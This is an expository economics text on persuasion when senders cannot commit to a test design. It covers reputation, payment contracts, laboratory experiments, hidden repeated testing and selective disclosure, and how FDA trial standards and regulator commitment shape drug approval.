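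Best and Quigley's later paper, *Persuasion for the long run*, shows that a less detailed record works better. If the public record contains only coarse summary statistics, as online rating systems often do, the sender can get her full-commitment payoff without any punishment along the way that lowers payoffs. Roughly, a judge who knows only that she has kept to her quota over many cases can't tell whether she is about to use it up, so he has to treat every match as an average one, with a posterior of 0.5.

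A sender can also build a reputation in other ways. In Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti's model, as Lin and Liu describe it, the sender may be a type who always follows a fixed reporting rule, which gives other senders a reason to imitate that type. Pei studies a sender with a private, persistent cost of lying and works out when this is enough to give her the full-commitment payoff.

All of this depends on later receivers learning the truth about earlier cases. A drug regulator may eventually learn that a drug he approved doesn't work, but he rarely learns that a drug he rejected works. Courts seldom learn for certain that a person they convicted was innocent.

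### Fines, refunds and the cost of lying

Money can also make a promise believable. Geffner's *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies payments that the parties promise before the state is drawn. The payments depend on the receiver's decision and on the state, which someone verifies afterwards. His examples include a shopkeeper's guarantee and a customer's tip for a successful repair.

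Suppose a drug company knows whether its drug works but can't prove it, and an approval is worth 1 to the company. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the regulator ignores the company's claims and approves nothing. Now suppose the company signs a contract to pay a fine of 2 to an outside fund if the regulator approves a drug that turns out to be useless. The company will then recommend only drugs that work, so the regulator can trust it and approves 30 in 100 drugs.

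The company can do better with a lottery. It publicly commits to a contract under which the fine applies with probability 4/7, and it privately learns whether the fine applies before making its recommendation. If the fine applies, it recommends only working drugs, and if it doesn't, it recommends everything. It therefore recommends all 30 working drugs and three in seven of the 70 useless ones, or 30. The regulator's posterior after a recommendation is 0.5, so he approves all 60 recommended drugs, as under full commitment. The company never pays a fine, because it never recommends a useless drug when one applies.

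Geffner proves this equivalence in general. When the sender can promise payments only to outsiders and can randomize in private, her best payoff is the same as under Bayesian persuasion. If she can also pay the receiver, the problem is equivalent to persuasion with added payments for following her advice. When the receiver chooses between two actions, the sender needs a lottery over at most two contracts that differ in only one state, as in the example.

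Paying the receiver can even replace evidence. Suppose the regulator loses 1 by approving a useless drug and gains 1 by approving a working one, in the same units as the company's payoff. If the company promises to refund 4/7 of his loss on each useless drug, he is willing to approve all 100 without seeing any evidence. The company pays out 40 and keeps 60, the same payoff as under commitment.

These schemes need an enforceable contract and a reliable way to determine the state after the decision. Geffner shows that if both sides make their promises simultaneously, their total payoff can be lower than in any equilibrium without payments.

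A sender's costs of lying can have a similar effect. Suppose the prosecutor must spend resources, or risk her career, to turn a mismatch into a match. If this costs her at least as much as a conviction is worth, she leaves the results alone and still wins convictions 60 percent of the time. If it costs less, the judge can't convict on every match, because the prosecutor would then turn every mismatch into a match. Nguyen and Tan model a sender who can distort her messages at a cost. Perez-Richet and Skreta study one who can tamper with what goes into the test, as a company might by choosing unrepresentative patients. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) describes the costs in Nguyen and Tan's model as making the sender more credible.

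### Do people use commitment in the laboratory?

Fréchette and colleagues tested the theory with 384 undergraduates at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the color correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. The prior probability of red was therefore 1/3, and the receiver's threshold for guessing red was 1/2. The sender's best test always reports a red ball as red and reports a blue ball as red half the time, which leads a rational receiver to guess red two-thirds of the time.

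Each sender first chose a reporting plan, which set the chance of each message for each color. She then learned the color and could revise her plan. The receiver saw only the original plan and stated a guess for every message he might receive. The computer took the message from the original plan with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, depending on the group. Senders could lie in half of the groups, and could send only a true message or an empty one in the other half. Subjects kept the same role for 25 rounds, with a new partner each time, and the analysis used the last ten rounds.

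The researchers measured how much information the sender conveyed, using the correlation between the ball's color and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. A correlation of 0 means that she revealed nothing useful, and 1 means that she revealed everything.

| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Senders can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
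| Senders can only hide: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Senders can only hide: observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

As the theory predicts, senders who could lie revealed more when they were more firmly bound, and senders who could only hide the truth revealed less. Senders who could lie also revealed about the same amount at 80 percent commitment as at 100. The theory predicts this too, because both levels are above the critical value, which is one half with these parameters.

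The same senders also behaved differently once they were free to revise their plans. At 80 percent commitment, senders who could lie had a correlation of 0.43 in their original plans and only 0.02 in their revisions. Among senders who could only hide information, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.99. Receivers largely anticipated this. When a "red" message sent under the original plan would have justified guessing red, they guessed red much more often at 100 percent commitment than at 20 percent.

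The sizes of the effects fit the theory less well. With full commitment, the two rules should lead to the same amount of information, but the correlation was 0.77 when senders could only hide the truth and 0.34 when they could lie. Receivers' behavior may explain some of this gap. Most of them guessed red once the posterior passed a personal threshold, and the thresholds varied, so a sender who aimed for exactly 0.5 lost some receivers. Against the typical receiver, the sender's best plan would have had a correlation of 0.75 if she could only hide the truth and 0.60 if she could lie, with posteriors of about 0.71 and 0.57 after the persuasive message. Both posteriors are above 0.5, as they would be if the sender left a margin because she was unsure of the threshold. But receivers' behavior would account for only about a third of the gap.

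Fréchette and colleagues attribute most of the rest to *commitment-blind* senders, who chose their original plan as if nothing bound them to it. In the groups with 80 percent commitment, about 30 percent of strategies under the lying rule were commitment-blind. These senders planned to say "red" whatever the color, which gave the receiver no information and led to almost no red guesses. Under the other rule, about a third of strategies were commitment-blind. These senders planned to show every red ball and hide every blue one, which revealed the color. The same mistake therefore reduces the information sent under the lying rule and increases it under the other.

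Other senders understood the game well. Under the lying rule, 46 percent of strategies were close to the prediction, with a correlation of 0.51. A statistical model that combined the typical strategies with random mistakes reproduced 70 to 80 percent of the gap between the two rules. An aversion to lying would not explain the gap, because senders who disliked lying would reveal more than predicted when they could lie, and these senders revealed less.

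The experiment doesn't show why some senders did not respond to commitment. They may have misunderstood how it worked, held wrong beliefs about receivers, or copied what they planned to do later. Choosing a whole reporting plan is also harder than choosing one message.

Other experiments, as Fréchette and colleagues summarize them, gave senders simpler tasks. Nguyen let senders choose from a small set of ready-made plans, and a large fraction chose the optimal plan given how receivers behaved, which revealed only part of the truth. Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov built some of the predicted behavior into the task and found that senders' strategies were close to the prediction on average. Their senders also gained more from receivers by choosing information than by offering money. Au and Li let senders choose the posteriors directly, so receivers didn't have to apply Bayes' rule. Their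 results still departed from the standard theory, and their model adds reciprocity, the tendency to return good or bad treatment.

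## Hidden experiments and suspicion of missing evidence

A sender can mislead a receiver without changing any results by running a test several times and showing only the best outcome. Suppose a company wants a buyer to adopt its product. Half of such products are good, so p is 0.5. The buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 3 from a bad one, so q is 0.75. The company's best single test passes every good product and a third of bad ones. The buyer then adopts two-thirds of products, and three-quarters of those are good.

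Now the company runs this test three times in secret and shows the buyer one pass if it gets any. A good product always passes. A bad one fails all three times with probability (2/3)³, or about 0.30, so the company has a pass to show for 70 percent of bad products instead of 33. A naive buyer, who believes he is looking at the only test, adopts about 85 products in 100, and only 59 percent of them are good. His results get worse with every extra try:

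| Tests run in secret | Products adopted per 100 | Share of adopted products that are good | Naive buyer's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | 75% | 0 |
| 2 | 77.8 | 64% | −33 |
| 3 | 85.2 | 59% | −56 |
| 5 | 93.4 | 54% | −80 |
| 10 | 99.1 | 50% | −97 |

Every pass behind these figures is genuine, but this buyer doesn't know how the sender produced the evidence. The earlier result that evidence can't leave a receiver worse off assumes that he does. Kamenica answers the worry about repeated testing by noting that "run test A, then perhaps test B" is itself one experiment, but this answer also works only if the receiver can see the whole plan.

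### A buyer who expects hidden tests

If the buyer knows that the company ran three tests, a pass raises his probability that the product is good to only 0.59, and he declines. The company then needs a more accurate test. A bad product can have at most a one-in-three chance of passing at least one of the three tries, so each try can pass only about 12.6 percent of bad products. A pass on that test would imply a posterior of 0.89 if the company had run it only once. The buyer allows for failures he may not have seen and arrives at 0.75, which is just enough for him to buy. The company sells to two-thirds of buyers, as it would under full commitment, and the buyer again gains nothing.

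Hidden repetition is easier for the company to overcome than the tampering in the last section. If the company can rewrite reports often enough, even a perfect official test won't persuade anyone. With hidden repetition, a perfect test still persuades, because it never passes a bad product however many times the company runs it. So a company that can design any test can always find one accurate enough to persuade.

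The buyer usually won't know how many tests the company could run. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a sender who alone knows her capacity for testing, which depends on things like funding, time and the availability of experts. She designs her experiments, sees the results and can disclose any subset of them, but she cannot fake a result. The receiver sees only the design and outcome of the experiments the sender discloses.

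Their main example uses the product above. The company can run exactly n tests with probability r(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, which averages 1/r tests. It runs the same test as often as it can and shows one pass if it gets any. Arieli and Stewart calculate that the test must pass every good product and a share r/(r + 2) of bad ones.

If r is one half, the company can run two tests on average, and each test passes 20 percent of bad products. Half of companies run it once, a quarter twice, an eighth three times. The chance that a bad product fails every test is

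0.8/2 + 0.8²/4 + 0.8³/8 + … = 2/3.

A third of bad products end up with a pass, so the buyer's posterior after a pass is exactly 0.75. It would be 0.83 if the buyer took the pass at face value. If companies could run ten tests on average, each test's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 5 percent to keep the posterior at 0.75.

The chance of a sale varies around this average with the number of tests a company can run. It is 60 percent for a company that can run only one test, 68 percent for two, and 74 percent for three. The buyer discounts all their results equally because he can't tell the companies apart. A company that could prove it had run only one test would avoid this discount, so it could use a weaker test and sell 67 percent of the time.

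### Why the sender keeps to the stronger test

The company does best to run the expected test as often as it can. If it shows a pass from the old test, which has a false-positive rate of one in three, the buyer will see the test's design and know it isn't the one he expected. He may conclude that the company ran it many times, and decline. Secretly running some other test just to learn the quality doesn't help either, because the company wants the sale whatever the quality is.

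This equilibrium depends on the buyer having a response that deters the company from showing him anything else. Arieli and Stewart call this response a *punishing action*. It must be the receiver's best choice under some belief, and in every state the sender must like it no better than any of the actions she would get under full commitment. They prove that if such an action exists and the sender can always run at least one experiment, some equilibrium gives her the full-commitment payoff. This also holds when she sees each outcome before choosing the next experiment.

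A sender with transparent motives ranks the receiver's actions in the same order in every state, so the one she likes least among those he takes under full commitment is always a punishing action. For the company, that action is a refusal to buy.

Things are different for a sender like the used-car seller in the last section, who would rather keep her good cars. In one of Arieli and Stewart's examples, the prior is one half and the receiver needs a posterior of two-thirds to accept. The sender gets 1 from a rejection, and from an acceptance she gets slightly more than 5/3 if the state is bad and slightly more than 2/3 if it is good. Neither response works as a punishment, because a sender with a good car prefers rejection and one with a bad car prefers acceptance.

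Suppose half of these sellers can run one test and half can run two. A seller with two tests can use the first to copy the others and the second to find out whether the car is good. If it is, she shows nothing and keeps it. If buyers still bought as they would under full commitment, sellers would earn more on average than the full-commitment payoff. But that payoff is the most they can earn when buyers' beliefs are correct, so buyers can't behave this way in equilibrium.

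The other condition, that the sender can always run at least one experiment, matters a great deal when the receiver can only accept or reject. Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender with transparent motives loses nothing from sometimes having no evidence only if, in every state, the chance of having none is no higher than the probability that she gets her worst action under full commitment. Under the best test for an accept-or-reject receiver, the receiver never rejects a good proposal, so that probability is zero when the proposal is good. Any chance of having no test therefore leaves the sender worse off.

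The loss is modest, though. Suppose one company in ten can't run a test. The buyer can't adopt when he sees no result, because every company with a failed test would then hide it. So he rejects the products of companies that couldn't test, including the good ones, and the company's chance of a sale falls from 67 percent to 60.

### A public test followed by private ones

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei study a sender who runs a public experiment and may then run more in private, disclosing whichever of those results she chooses. The receiver doesn't know how many more she can run. The sender seems better off than she would be without the public experiment, but she may not get her full-commitment payoff.

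Their example has three actions, which can stand for the number of units a buyer orders. He orders nothing if the probability that the product is good is below 1/3, two units if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and three units if it is higher. The company wants to sell as many units as possible. Suppose 20 products in 100 are good. The company's best public test passes all 20 good products and half of the 80 bad ones. A product that passes is good with probability 20/60, or 1/3, so the buyer orders two units. The company sells 120 units per 100 products, compared with 60 if the test revealed the truth.

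Now suppose half of companies can privately run one more test, a perfect one, after a pass. If the product is good, the company shows the result and the buyer orders three units instead of two. If the product is bad, the company says nothing and hopes the buyer will still order two.

He won't if he understands the situation. Of the 60 products that passed, 10 good ones come with proof. The products without proof are 10 good ones and 40 bad ones, so the buyer's posterior for them is 0.2, and he orders nothing. The company would have been better off if nobody could run a second test. It can reduce this loss with a more accurate public test. If that test passed only 25 bad products, the company could still sell 105 units, with the buyer ordering three units when he saw a well-chosen private result and two when he saw none. The buyer would gain too, because at a posterior of 2/3 he strictly prefers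 ordering to not ordering.

Dai and colleagues trace the problem to *non-credible beliefs*. A belief is non-credible if the sender would do better by proving one of the states it leaves possible. In the example, a posterior of 1/3 is non-credible because proof that the product is good would raise the order from two units to three. A posterior of 0 is credible because the buyer is already certain that the product is bad. Any posterior of 2/3 or more is also credible because the buyer already orders the maximum.

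They prove that if the best experiment leads to a non-credible belief, then for some distributions of the number of private tests, every equilibrium leaves the sender worse off by at least a fixed amount. The theorem applies when the sender prefers higher actions and higher states make the receiver want higher actions. In the proof, a sender who can run t + 1 private tests can copy one who can run t, then use the last test to reveal the truth whenever the receiver is left with a non-credible belief, showing the result only if it helps her. Each extra test therefore benefits her. If the possible numbers of tests range over many values, all of them reasonably likely, these gains add up to more than the largest payoff she could have, which is a contradiction.

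A little uncertainty about how many private tests the sender can run may not hurt her. In another of their examples, the actions are worth 0, 2, 3 and 3.5 to the sender, and she can run one private test with probability 2/3 and none otherwise. She still gets her full-commitment payoff, although both of the beliefs she produces are non-credible. She prefers a vaguer private test that gets her the action worth 3 more often to one that proves the state is good.

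When the receiver knows exactly how many private tests the sender can run, the difficulty disappears. She can run that many worthless tests, such as coin tosses, and show him all of them, so he knows she can't be hiding one. Dai and colleagues show that she then gets her full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

### Why a yes-or-no decision escapes the problem

Dai and colleagues point out that the judge's two posteriors, 0 and q, are both credible because the prosecutor has no reason to run a further test after either result of her best investigation. She can therefore win convictions against 60 defendants in 100 in some equilibrium, whatever the judge thinks about how many other tests she might have run.

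The definition gives the same answer for the regulator who faces four kinds of drug, a case they don't discuss. Under the company's best trial, he rejects only drugs he would reject if he knew their quality. The company therefore couldn't change his mind by proving anything about a rejected drug, and it gains nothing by proving anything about an approved one.

This escape depends on a test that never fails a good proposal, but real tests sometimes do. The laboratory in the earlier example found no match for 3 of the 30 guilty defendants, so a prosecutor who received "no match" would have a reason to quietly order another test and show the judge only a match. The judge would then have to ask how many tests the prosecutor had tried.

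Even with the ideal test, the theorem shows only that a good equilibrium for the prosecutor exists. If the judge can't put an upper limit on the number of private tests, another equilibrium gives her no more than full disclosure would. In it, the judge assumes the worst that the evidence allows unless she proves guilt, because however many results she shows him, she could have hidden one more that cleared the defendant. She can do no better than order a DNA test, so she wins 30 convictions and every verdict is correct.

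So the judge can do better when he has no idea how many tests the prosecutor can run. His verdicts may then be right every time, whereas if he knows the number, they are right 70 times in 100 in every equilibrium. He doesn't need to commit to anything, because acquitting is his best choice given what he suspects. But the prosecutor has to expect his suspicion, and the model doesn't determine whether they reach this equilibrium or the one with 60 convictions.

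### What the receiver may believe after a surprise

The two papers seem to disagree about the buyer who can order two units or three. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem gives the company the full-commitment payoff because it has transparent motives, while Dai and colleagues prove that the company can get less. Part of the difference comes from the public experiment, but most of it comes from the papers' different assumptions about what the receiver can believe when the sender shows him something unexpected.

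Arieli and Stewart's main theorem uses *weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. Each player does what is best given his or her beliefs, and those beliefs follow Bayes' rule after any event that has positive probability in equilibrium. After an event with zero probability, the receiver may believe anything. So if the company unexpectedly showed conclusive proof that its product was good, the buyer could conclude that it was bad and order nothing. Expecting this, the company has no reason to depart from its original plan and show the proof.

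Dai and colleagues use a stricter notion, *perfect extended Bayesian equilibrium*, under which the receiver must believe proof even if he didn't expect to see it. The buyer can no longer threaten to disbelieve it, so the company is tempted to reveal good news. The receiver must also take the evidence at face value if he knows the maximum number of tests and the sender shows him that many.

Arieli and Stewart give a reason for letting surprises change the receiver's beliefs so freely. An unexpected test reveals nothing the sender privately knew about the state, because she hadn't learned anything when she chose it. But it may change the receiver's beliefs about how many tests she could run, and therefore about what she is hiding. This is a good reason to discount an unexpected test that is merely favorable, but not to reject proof, since no hidden result could outweigh it.

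They also solve a version in which the receiver must believe any evidence that rules out a state. The punishment may vary with the evidence, but it must be a sensible response to some state that the evidence leaves open. For a sender with transparent motives, this condition is equivalent to requiring that all the beliefs be credible. The two papers' results therefore agree for a receiver who can only accept or reject. In the product example, a company with only failures knows that its product is bad, so it never has surprising proof to offer.

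### Tests that cost money or have fixed accuracy

Testing costs can partly substitute for commitment. Suppose each test costs the company a tenth of what a sale is worth, and it can run as many as it likes. If the test passes a third of bad products, a company whose product fails will test again, since a one-in-three chance of a sale is worth more than the cost of another test. It will keep testing until it gets a pass, so the buyer should ignore the result. If the test passes only a tenth of bad products, another try is no longer worth paying for, and the buyer can treat a pass as the result of a single test.

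Mike Felgenhauer and Petra Loerke study private testing of this kind when the sender pays for each experiment and designs it as she likes. In the equilibrium that is best for her, she runs only one. Felgenhauer and Elisabeth Schulte study the case where the sender has to use experiments of a fixed accuracy.

The buyer's position changes when the test is fixed, because repeating it can identify good products that it missed. Suppose the company's only test passes 80 percent of good products and 10 percent of bad ones. If the company runs it once, the buyer adopts 40 good products and 5 bad ones per 100, for a total gain of 25. If the company secretly runs it twice and shows one pass, his gain falls to 19.5, and with three tries it falls to 9. With four tries, his posterior after seeing one pass is only 0.744, so he declines.

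The buyer can then ask for two passes. At least two tests out of four are passed by 97 percent of good products and only 5 percent of bad ones. He adopts about 49 good products and fewer than 3 bad ones, for a gain of about 41, compared with 25 from one honest test. He doesn't need to commit to this rule in advance, because a company that can show only one pass out of four probably has a bad product, so he wants to turn it down. He does have to know roughly how many tests the company could run.

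Extra favorable evidence doesn't always help. In *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, Antić and Pei (2026) study people who pass signals on to their successors, as when parents tell their children that hard work pays. The children don't know how many signals their parents left out. Each extra piece of good news also reveals another stretch of experience in which the parents may have concealed bad news, so a mildly favorable signal can do more harm than good. As communication between generations becomes more reliable, people pass on only the most favorable kind of signal.

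A rule about the order of disclosure can also limit selection. In Lou's *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023), a professor wants to persuade a dean to give her a raise. She can withhold later experiments, but if she shows the outcome of one, she must also show all the earlier ones. For the company and the buyer, such a rule would make the stronger test unnecessary. If the first test fails, the product is certainly bad, and the company couldn't show a later pass without also showing that failure.

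Felgenhauer (2017), in *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, finds a case in which secrecy makes persuasion possible. The receiver sees that a result is favorable, but learning how the sender produced it takes effort, as a politician might have to read a report to judge its conclusion. Suppose there is one public experiment. If the receiver expected to check it, the sender would choose the design that leaves him indifferent between accepting and rejecting. He would then gain nothing from checking, so he wouldn't check. Knowing this, the sender would run a meaningless test that always comes out in her favor. The receiver expects that and rejects, however little effort checking takes.

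When the sender experiments in private, a receiver who checks and finds an unexpectedly weak design can suspect that she is hiding bad results from better tests and reasonably reject. The threat of rejection forces her to use a design good enough to be worth checking, and persuasion can succeed if the costs of testing and checking are low enough.

In the equilibrium that is best for the sender, she starts with an informative experiment and uses the result if it is favorable. If it isn't, she sometimes gives up and sometimes runs an empty test that always gives the answer she wants. The receiver checks some of the time. She is willing both to give up and to run the empty test only if the chance that he doesn't check equals the cost of the test divided by the value of approval to her. If the test costs 2 percent of that value, he has to check 98 percent of the time. Felgenhauer shows that some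 empty evidence appears in every equilibrium with persuasion.

### Are people suspicious enough?

All of these results assume that the receiver is suspicious to the right degree. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in a simple laboratory game where senders chose whether to disclose private information. If receivers were suspicious enough of silence, unraveling would lead almost all senders to disclose. Instead, senders disclosed favorable information and withheld the rest.

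Jin and colleagues also asked players what they believed. The senders who withheld most tended to expect receivers to be lenient, and on average their expectations were accurate. The receivers' choices and stated beliefs suggested that many were not skeptical enough about information they hadn't seen, at least without repeated feedback. So the senders benefited from hiding bad news.

The buyer who isn't shown the failed tests probably has a harder task than these receivers. In the laboratory, receivers could see when the sender said nothing and ask themselves why. The buyer sees a genuine pass and has to think of the missing results unprompted.

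Being somewhat suspicious protects him only in part. Suppose the company can submit one result and runs its test five times. The buyer treats the result as the best of however many tries he assumes, and the company, knowing his assumption, uses the least accurate test that will still convince him:

| Tries the buyer assumes | Products adopted per 100 | Share of adopted products that are good | Buyer's total gain |
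|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.4 | 54% | −80 |
| 2 | 81.9 | 61% | −46 |
| 3 | 74.6 | 67% | −24 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 75% | 0 |
| 10 | 59.2 | 84% | +22 |

A buyer who assumes three tries when there were five still loses almost a quarter of what he would lose by adopting everything. A buyer who assumes ten does better than one who correctly assumes five. Overestimating the number of tries helps him for the same reason that a low prior helps the pessimistic judge.

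Like the judge's pessimism, this suspicion is useful only if the company can respond with a better test. Suppose its only test passes every good product and 5 percent of bad ones. If the company tries five times, the posterior after a pass is about 0.82, and a buyer who knows the number of tries adopts the product and gains 16 per 100. A buyer who assumes ten tries puts the posterior at 0.71, declines every product, and gains nothing.

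## Drug approval: trials designed and paid for by the applicant

A drug regulator usually knows how many tests lie behind a pass, unlike the buyer who saw one pass and had to guess. In the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people, so the agency learns which trials are planned. But the company designs the trials, pays for them and decides when to give up. It also profits from approval whether or not the drug works, so it closely resembles the sender in the basic model.

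### Who chooses what

Several choices in a trial's design affect how likely the trial is to succeed. The right-hand column below lists what the FDA asks for in *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), its draft advice to companies.

| The company's choice | How it could favor approval | What the draft asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Enroll the patients most likely to respond | Patients like those who will take the drug, with exclusions only for scientific reasons |
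| Comparator | Compare with a weak or outdated treatment | Treatment that reflects the current standard of care |
| Endpoint | Measure something that moves early and easily | An outcome patients feel, or survival, where feasible |
| Analysis and stopping | Pick the analysis or cutoff date after seeing the data | A primary analysis fixed in advance, and secrecy about interim results |

In these documents "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. Under the draft, companies should discuss their plans with the agency no later than the end of phase 2, the mid-sized trials that precede the large, decisive "pivotal" trials. The FDA can block testing on people. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, cite figures for 2013, when the agency received 1,410 applications to begin testing, put 8.9 percent on hold and eventually authorized half of those on hold. If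 it allows testing, the agency gives its opinion on the design and then judges the result, and a company that ignores the advice risks rejection years later.

The experiment is mostly visible in advance, as the model requires, but the model leaves out the regulator's ability to argue about the experiment's design.

### How much evidence the law requires

US law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The law sets no threshold for the posterior probability or the error rate. For decades FDA generally interpreted it as requiring two trials. A 1997 law allowed one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results from a related disease, according to the FDA notice that accompanied the draft.

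In February 2026 FDA's commissioner, Makary, and the head of its biologics center, Prasad, announced that one trial would be the default. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, argue that drug developers now understand how their products work well enough that a second trial is often unnecessary. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Prasad and Makary had both left the agency by the end of May, but the draft guidance that FDA issued in June keeps their approach. Under the draft, FDA generally expects either one highly persuasive trial or an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, and it may still recommend a second trial. In August FDA still listed the document as a draft, "not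 for implementation".

Practice had changed earlier. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogs 6,763 studies linked to the new drugs that FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. From 2017 on, approvals most often had one supporting study.

Prasad and Makary give the statistical case for two trials themselves. With the usual test, an inert drug succeeds by chance in 250 trials out of 10,000. It succeeds twice in a row only about 6 times in 10,000. What this means for the regulator's posterior depends on the prior. Suppose a trial also detects 90 percent of working drugs:

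| Prior | Posterior after one successful trial | Posterior after two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.993 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

A regulator with a threshold of 0.9 could approve a drug on one trial if the prior is 0.3, but not if it is 0.1. For approval at the lower prior, the trial could pass at most about 1.1 percent of useless drugs, instead of 2.5 percent. The draft guidance similarly says that the usual significance level may let through too many false positives when scientists don't understand the disease or the drug's mechanism well.

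The second trial also has drawbacks. It would wrongly reject one in ten of the working drugs that passed the first, and Prasad and Makary estimate that a pivotal trial costs 30 to 150 million dollars. If the second trial were free, it would still be worthwhile for the regulator who loses 9 on a useless drug and gains 1 on a working one. With a prior of 0.3, his gain per 100 drugs is 11 with one trial and 24 with two. The case for requiring only one trial therefore rests on the second trial's cost and delay, and on confirmatory evidence partly replacing it.

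The threshold varies by disease. FDA says it accepts somewhat more uncertainty for life-threatening conditions without good treatments, because rejecting or delaying an effective drug does more harm there. In the model this is a lower q, which also lets a company that wants only approval supply weaker evidence, even if the reason for the flexibility is a good one.

### Research that arrives patient by patient

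So far the company has chosen a whole test at once. In real research, results come in gradually, collecting more data costs money, and someone has to decide when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in 1945 for a single person who both pays for the evidence and makes the decision. In his solution, the person keeps collecting data while the posterior stays between a lower and an upper limit, approves if it reaches the upper limit, and rejects if it reaches the lower one.

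Henry and Ottaviani divide the role of Wald's statistician between a company and a regulator. The company pays for the research and gets a fixed benefit from approval. The regulator pays nothing, gains from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one. Results are public as they arrive, and they drift upward if the drug works and downward if it doesn't, with random noise.

The company always controls the lower limit, since nobody can force it to keep spending. It gives up when the chance of reaching approval no longer justifies the cost of further research. The higher the posterior it must reach, the sooner it gives up. The upper limit depends on what the company and the regulator can each commit to.

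Take the regulator with q = 0.9 and a prior of 0.3, and ignore the cost of delay. Suppose research is expensive enough that a company facing a standard of 0.9 gives up once the posterior falls to 0.1. I have worked out the results per 100 drugs from the model, counting the company's gain in approvals after subtracting what it spends:

| Arrangement | Approval at | Company gives up at | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Regulator's gain | Company's gain |
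|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company in control, research free | 0.9 | 0 | 30 | 3.3 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Company in control, research costly | 0.9 | 0.10 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 11.6 |
| Regulator commits to a standard | 0.988 | 0.15 | 17.7 | 0.2 | 15.8 | 4.5 |
| Neither commits | none | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**The company in control.** The company may ask for approval only once, and the regulator must then approve or reject. He approves if the posterior is at least 0.9, so the company stops its research when the posterior reaches that threshold. The posterior starts at 0.3 and ends at 0.9 or 0.1, so it must reach 0.9 a quarter of the time to average 0.3. The regulator gains nothing, as in the basic model.

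When research is free and nobody minds waiting, this arrangement gives exactly the basic model's result of p/q, even though the company doesn't commit to an experiment in advance. The company wants to continue research until the regulator is ready to approve and then stop, so it doesn't need a commitment to keep it to that plan. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that sender commitment is unnecessary in this setting. This conclusion holds only if the results are public, or at least verifiable, and the regulator can see how long the research lasted. Otherwise the company could run trials in secret and report only the best.

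If neither side can commit, the regulator can answer a request for approval by asking for more data, and the company can continue after a refusal. At a posterior of 0.92, the regulator would gain a little by approving, but he asks for another hundred patients because he loses nothing by waiting and the results might expose a useless drug. A company that expects this at a prior of 0.3 never starts. My example is extreme because the regulator loses nothing from delay. If waiting hurts patients, he approves eventually and some research takes place, but both limits are still higher than when the company is in control.

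A regulator who can commit to an approval standard in advance chooses the one that is best for him, given how soon the company will give up. In the example, this standard is about 0.988. He would like to require certainty, but then the company would do no research.

This kind of commitment works in the opposite direction from the judge's announced standard, which kept the judge from accepting weak evidence after the test. The regulator can always ask for another patient, so he is tempted to demand too much evidence, and he gains by committing to a lower standard. That standard is still above q. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides prefer this to neither committing.

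They match the arrangements to the history of American drug regulation. From 1905, a council of the American Medical Association screened drugs using whatever evidence companies presented. It could decline to endorse a drug but couldn't ask for more research. After the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed some 106 people, a 1938 law created a formal approval process, and the FDA gradually gained the power to request further data. The 1962 amendments, which followed the thalidomide disaster, let the agency set standards before the research began. They use this history as an illustration and don't test the model against approval records.

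### Which arrangement is best for society

If research is free and nobody is impatient, a committed regulator demands and gets certainty about whether a drug works, so he approves every working drug and no useless ones.

When research is costly, the company abandons it too early under every arrangement because it ignores what patients gain, and a stricter approval standard makes it stop even earlier. It continues longest when it is in control. A regulator who cares only about patients ignores the company's benefit from approval and the cost of its research, so his standard may be too strict for society as a whole. Henry and Ottaviani prove that company control gives higher total welfare when research is costly enough or impatience is high enough.

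"Total" here includes the company's profit. In my example, when the regulator commits, the company gets 7.2 fewer approvals per 100 drugs and patients gain the equivalent of 15.8 working drugs. Company control is therefore better for society if an approval is worth more than about 2.2 times as much to the company as a working drug is to patients. If research is more expensive, so that the company would give up at 0.2 instead of 0.1, this threshold drops to 1.7. Anyone who counts only the patients would choose commitment in both cases, so the argument for company control depends in large part on whether profit should count.

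Prices matter for the same reason. A higher price moves money from patients to the company, which makes patients harder to satisfy and the company more eager to continue testing. Henry and Ottaviani find that company control is better above a certain price and commitment is better below it.

A regulator who counts everyone's payoff, including the cost of research, may set a tougher standard than he would apply case by case, purely to discourage testing. This happens when the drug's price is high and companies would otherwise run expensive trials that are worth a lot to them and little to anyone else. He can also do best by completely blocking research on an unpromising drug. A regulator who cares only about patients would never do that, because the company pays for the evidence.

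In this model, requiring one trial instead of two lowers the announced standard. Prasad and Makary expect a surge in drug development, as the model predicts. Whether the surge justifies approving more useless drugs depends on how far the two-trial standard was above the optimal standard, which they don't estimate.

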